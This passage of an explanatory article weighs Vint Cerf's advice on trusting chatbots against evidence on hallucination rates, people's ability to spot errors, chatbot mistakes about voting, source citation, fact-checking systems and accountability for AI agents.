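- DeepSeek V3.2 wrote the most accurate of the three, LLMpedia's *Vinton Cerf*. It gets his degrees right but has him at the telecoms company MCI from 1982 to 2005 without a break. He spent 1986 to 1994 at Kahn's research organisation, the Corporation for National Research Initiatives.

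Most of these errors put a real place or person from Cerf's life in the wrong role, which is what we would expect from conflation. The HTTP error misplaces credit, the same kind of mistake he complained about. The Llama and DeepSeek articles name his wife and two sons correctly, so information about his family was available to at least some later models. None of the three articles gives a date of death, but an encyclopedia article doesn't require one.

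The comparison is loose because the models are newer than the one Cerf used, the request was different, and one article per model is too few to estimate an error rate.

### Error rates in late 2026

The most useful source for hallucination rates is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of difficult factual questions from a company that compares models. Accuracy is the share of all questions a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of abstaining or answering partly, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of all answers are false. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

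In autumn 2026 Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and abstained or gave a partial answer on the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of only 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and abstained or gave a partial answer on only 10%.

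The scoring rule determines which of the two models ranks higher. On accuracy alone, Claude Fable 5.1 scores nine points higher than Gemini 4 Carbon. If three points were deducted for each error, Claude would score about 2 out of 100 and Gemini about 45, although either model might abstain more if told about the penalty.

Progress since Cerf's talks has been quick. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark that November, even the best models scored slightly above zero, so they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. The 2026 version is harder because the company removed questions that had become too easy.

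Retrieval, which lets a model look up documents while answering, can cut errors much further. Hu and colleagues repeated their questions about scientists with both scientists' profiles included in the prompt. DeepSeek V3.2's error rate at low effort fell from 37.2% to 3.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 23.9% to 0.2%, and GPT-5.2's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell to zero. This is close to a best case, because the researchers supplied the right documents and a real search may not find them. Kalai and colleagues note that when a search fails, the usual scoring still rewards a guess.

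## Is his advice on trusting chatbots sound?

Most of Cerf's advice is sound, and it works best when it sends people to a source outside the chatbot. It is weaker where it relies on people noticing that an answer looks wrong, because they are not good at that. He told users to think critically and to trust chatbots less when more is at stake. He wanted developers to show where answers come from and to add a second system that checks the first.

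### Match trust to the stakes

Cerf's example of a harmless use, which he gave to both NDTV and Battelle, was asking a chatbot for a story about an alien that had got into his wine cellar and was living on his Cabernet Sauvignon. His examples of high-risk uses were medical diagnosis, medical treatment and investment advice. In mvark's transcript of the NDTV interview, he says people should grade uses by their risk, and that planning a retirement portfolio needs more analysis than a chatbot provides.

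Simple arithmetic supports this. If a check would catch the error, it is worth making when

chance of an error × loss from acting on it > cost of checking

If an answer about a pension has a 5% chance of being wrong, and acting on a wrong answer would cost $10,000, checking it is worth up to $500. If a better model cuts the chance of error to 0.5%, checking is still worth up to $50. An error in the alien story costs nothing, so the story isn't worth checking, however unreliable the model is.

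Deciding how much to trust a chatbot based on the subject can mislead, though. A wrong answer about a voter registration deadline can make someone miss it, and they can't undo that, even though the question sounds minor. Some answers are also harder to check than others. A patient can't safely test a diagnosis the way a programmer can test generated code by running it.

The ease of checking some kinds of output helps explain why one of Cerf's remarks dated so quickly. In February 2023, SiliconANGLE quoted him as saying "The best applications right now are writing fiction." By late 2026 language models were writing large programs and proving open problems in mathematics, two fields in which a computer can do much of the checking. Cerf was already citing other uses in 2025, when Constellation Research's *Vint Cerf on AI, critical thinking, the internet's future* reported him stressing AI's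 value for speeding up software development and helping people with disabilities.

His advice about code has held up better. He told NDTV that he would view any software written by a language model "with great suspicion" and analyze it carefully before using it. Careful analysis is still sensible because tests find only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

Cerf also gave companies some of the responsibility. According to Battelle's transcript, he said nobody should take investment advice from a chatbot without evidence that its maker had taken "significant steps" to prevent bad advice. He thought it was too early to regulate language models themselves and preferred to require companies that offer high-risk applications to show evidence of safety, and perhaps accept liability for harm. He did not consider exam results sufficient evidence, because passing the written bar exam doesn't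 make a model a lawyer.

### Ask where it came from

Cerf described critical thinking most fully in ConnectSafely's *Internet Pioneer Vint Cerf on What They Did Right* (2023), a podcast transcript. He compared it to the scientific method and said people should ask where information came from and whether anything corroborates it. He told NDTV that people should also consider motive, such as what the material is for and whether someone is trying to persuade them. He told Battelle that users should also ask the chatbot which websites it drew on and whether sources they trust agree.

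The question about motive is the least useful of these for spotting hallucinations. Cerf recommended it in an answer about deepfakes, which people make on purpose, but nobody was trying to mislead him when a chatbot gave him relatives he doesn't have.

Asking a chatbot for its sources can also fail. If the model is working from memory, it generates the list of sources the same way it generates the answer, so the list may be false too. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write. Asking for sources helps only if the user then opens the source and finds the claim in it.

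Cerf wanted to teach these habits through an "internet driver's license". He thought internet users needed something like the lessons teenagers take on road dangers and defensive driving before they get the car keys. He told Battelle that he wasn't arguing for a compulsory test, so the license is really a course. He was still recommending it in April 2025.

Cerf offered no evidence that such a course would work. ConnectSafely's host, Larry Magid, gave him a reason to doubt it. Magid had written volumes on computer security, yet he nearly fell for a scam that convinced him his wife was in danger. Panic is less of a problem for someone reading a chatbot's answer, but laziness may be a bigger one. Cerf admitted that many people won't ask his questions "because it takes work", and that they readily accept false statements that fit what they already believe. His examples of successful public campaigns,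 on seat belts and smoking, combined persuasion with legal penalties.

### Can people tell when a chatbot is wrong?

In his January 2025 essay, Cerf warned that language models seem persuasive even when they are wrong because "their output sounds convincingly confident". Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge whether a model is right in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be right.

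The researchers also measured the model's own confidence from the probabilities it gave to tokens, then compared how well the two kinds of rating separated right answers from wrong ones. The table below shows how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Type of question | Model's own confidence | People reading its explanations |
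|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM2 | Multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | Short answer | 78% | 59% |

People did only slightly better than chance at spotting errors, although the models had much better information about which answers were doubtful. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at it. On the multiple-choice questions, their main error was to trust the models too much. They chose the model's answer in 82% of responses. When they rejected it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

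This supports Cerf's warning about tone, but it is evidence against the idea that a suspicious reader can catch errors by reading carefully. It doesn't count against his advice to look for corroboration, because the researchers told participants not to look up the short answers, and most participants had no expertise in the subjects of the multiple-choice questions.

The models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, are also old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. Each model got only about half of its questions right. People would probably overrate a current model less on everyday questions, because more of its answers would be right.

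Steyvers and colleagues also found a partial remedy. In another experiment, each explanation began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence rose with the certainty of the wording. In the cases where the wording matched the model's own confidence, people were better at judging whether its answers were correct. Their own choices on the multiple-choice questions did not improve, presumably because learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell you the right one. Still, the result suggests developers could fix part of the problem by changing how chatbots express doubt, which would take users less effort than a course in critical thinking.

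### Voting

When Battelle asked how AI might strengthen democracy, Cerf worried that people would use chatbots to decide how to vote without knowing whether the answers were valid. The American midterm elections of November 2026 provided some evidence on this. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report, describes a study of seven chatbots and AI search tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. About 14% of the tools' October answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated.

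Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, adds that 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Error rates depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

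Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface. OpenAI also challenged parts of the findings. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 12% of answers to general voting questions in English were inaccurate or outdated, close to the nonprofit's 14%. The study's headline figure is 29%, twice as high as the nonprofit's, because it includes answers that were only incomplete or unclear (16%). In two of the inaccurate answers, the chatbot Muse Spark put Election Day on 4 November, a day late.

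Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a higher error rate from a Forum AI study, which found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections. That study came out in May, used four chatbots and counted any factual error, so it doesn't show that a third of voters would have got the wrong date.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots did better on foreign propaganda, debunking false narratives about three-quarters of the time. One expert it interviewed said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if three-quarters of a class managed that with a search engine. Another, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, pointed out that search tools had never been neutral or perfectly useful either.

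A chatbot should therefore be compared with what the voter would otherwise have used. A voter checking a rumor may do better with a chatbot than with a careless search. For a registration deadline, an election office's website is a better source than either, and checking it takes a few minutes.

### Show where the answer came from

Cerf mainly asked developers for provenance. He told Fast Company that they needed some way to link a chatbot's output to its input, and he didn't claim to know how. "Input" could mean the pages a chatbot has just retrieved from the web, which it can cite, or the text that trained the model, which is much harder to link to an answer.

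Chatbots now routinely cite sources. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the nonprofit's midterm study covered 151,872 answers with 1,571,181 citations, or about ten per answer. The citations evidently did not prevent errors, though the average doesn't show whether wrong answers had fewer citations than correct ones.

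The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC examined citations more directly in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated about 3,000 answers to news questions. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. A cited page may not contain the claim or may be out of date, so users have to open the link to check.

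The best-known tool for searching training text is OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025. It looks through trillions of tokens for passages that match a model's answer word for word and displays the documents within seconds. This is possible because the institute publishes its models' training text. A company that keeps its training text secret would have to provide such a tool itself.

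The OLMoTrace paper warns that a match between an answer and a training document does not prove that the document influenced the answer. The same sentence may appear in thousands of documents, and a common phrase could come from general patterns in the language. A document can also influence an answer without sharing any of its exact wording.

A word-for-word match also doesn't show that an answer is true, because the model may have conflated facts about different people. Suppose a model writes that Cerf "invented the World Wide Web while working at CERN". The quoted words might match many accurate articles about Tim Berners-Lee. A user who read those articles would discover the mistake, but one who saw only that the text had a match might trust it more.

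Cerf told Battelle that users should decide for themselves whether a statement's origin indicated its accuracy. He made a similar point about deepfakes in the NDTV interview, suggesting digital signatures, which use cryptography to show who made a file. Signatures work only if the maker is willing to be identified, and a signed file can still be false.

### Add a second system to check the first

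The "artificial super ego" in Cerf's Freud impression sounded like a censor for the model that generates the text. In his January 2025 essay, he described something closer to a fact-checker, with developers linking language models to systems with specialised abilities, such as mathematics, or to knowledge graphs (databases of facts and the relations between them). He thought these combinations were "still unreliable".

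The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues included a simple checker of this kind. For the short-answer questions, they asked a small version of GPT-4o for an answer, then gave the answer back to it and asked whether it was true or false. The 78% in the table comes from that second step. Even when checking its own work, the model was much better than human readers at telling right answers from wrong ones, though it still ranked the wrong answer above the right one in more than one pair in five.

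A model that checks its own answers will tend to accept any false statement it has learned firmly. A checker that looks up the facts in an independent source can catch some of those errors, if the source is right.

Even a good checker raises false alarms. In an invented case, a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the checker catches 80% of the wrong answers but also flags 10% of the right ones. It misses 20 errors, so about 2.4% of the answers it passes are wrong, down from 10% without the checker. But it also flags 90 right answers, so more than half of its warnings are mistaken. Users might learn to ignore the warnings, or developers might make the checker more lenient. The extra warnings could well be worth it for a medical chatbot, but they would only be a nuisance for the alien story.

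### When the model acts

Most of this advice assumes that a person reads the answer before anyone acts on it. By 2025 Cerf was more concerned with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as buying tickets or moving money. An agent can act on a false statement before anyone can question it. In his essay that January, Cerf predicted that the models' ease of use and "superficial appearance of rationality" would almost certainly lead to unwarranted trust. People value convenience over risk, he wrote, and tend to think "it won't happen to me".

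Cerf's remedies for agents are therefore aimed at the people who build and run them. InternetUA's *«Батько інтернету» Вінтон Серф* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a video interview, lists three:

- Agents should leave audit trails that would stand up in court.
- A person or a company must always answer for what an agent does, because nobody can put the blame on software.
- Agents from different developers need common standards for dealing with each other.

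He also noted that a parent can punish a child by taking away a phone, but nothing comparable works on an AI system. He thinks a chatbot's use of the word "I" hides this difference because it encourages people to assume the system has human experience and moral limits.

Constellation Research's *The Human Edge in an Age of Agentic AI* gives more detail on the audit trails, which should let investigators reconstruct what an agent decided, on whose authority, and which data or instructions affected the outcome. Cerf wanted cryptography to make the records verifiable. He also argued that agents need more precise languages for asking each other to do things and confirming what they have done. CircleID reports that he made the same point at a 2026 panel, saying that natural language was too ambiguous for machines to coordinate reliably.

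This is a good way to find out what went wrong. If an agent buys the wrong shares, a log can show the order, the instruction behind it and the web page the agent relied on. It cannot fully show why the model misread the page, which depends on billions of parameters. A log also helps only after the purchase, so an agent handling large sums would still need spending limits or a person to approve the order.

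Soon after leaving Google in 2026, Cerf joined the advisory council of Innovation Labs, a group that wants to give each AI agent a lasting identity. The group's system, DNSid, would tie that identity to an existing domain name and back it with cryptographic proof, according to The Next Web's *A father of the internet wants to give AI agents an identity*. Cerf said he was concerned about what authority agents have, where they got it and "who is accountable".

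He has a potential conflict of interest here too. Innovation Labs belongs to Identity Digital, which runs domain-name registries and could profit if every agent needed a domain name, although the group says it won't hold the registration data. The proposal also covers only part of what he asked for. If agents had verified identities, the victim of a bad transaction would know whom to pursue, but a properly identified agent could still act on a false statement.
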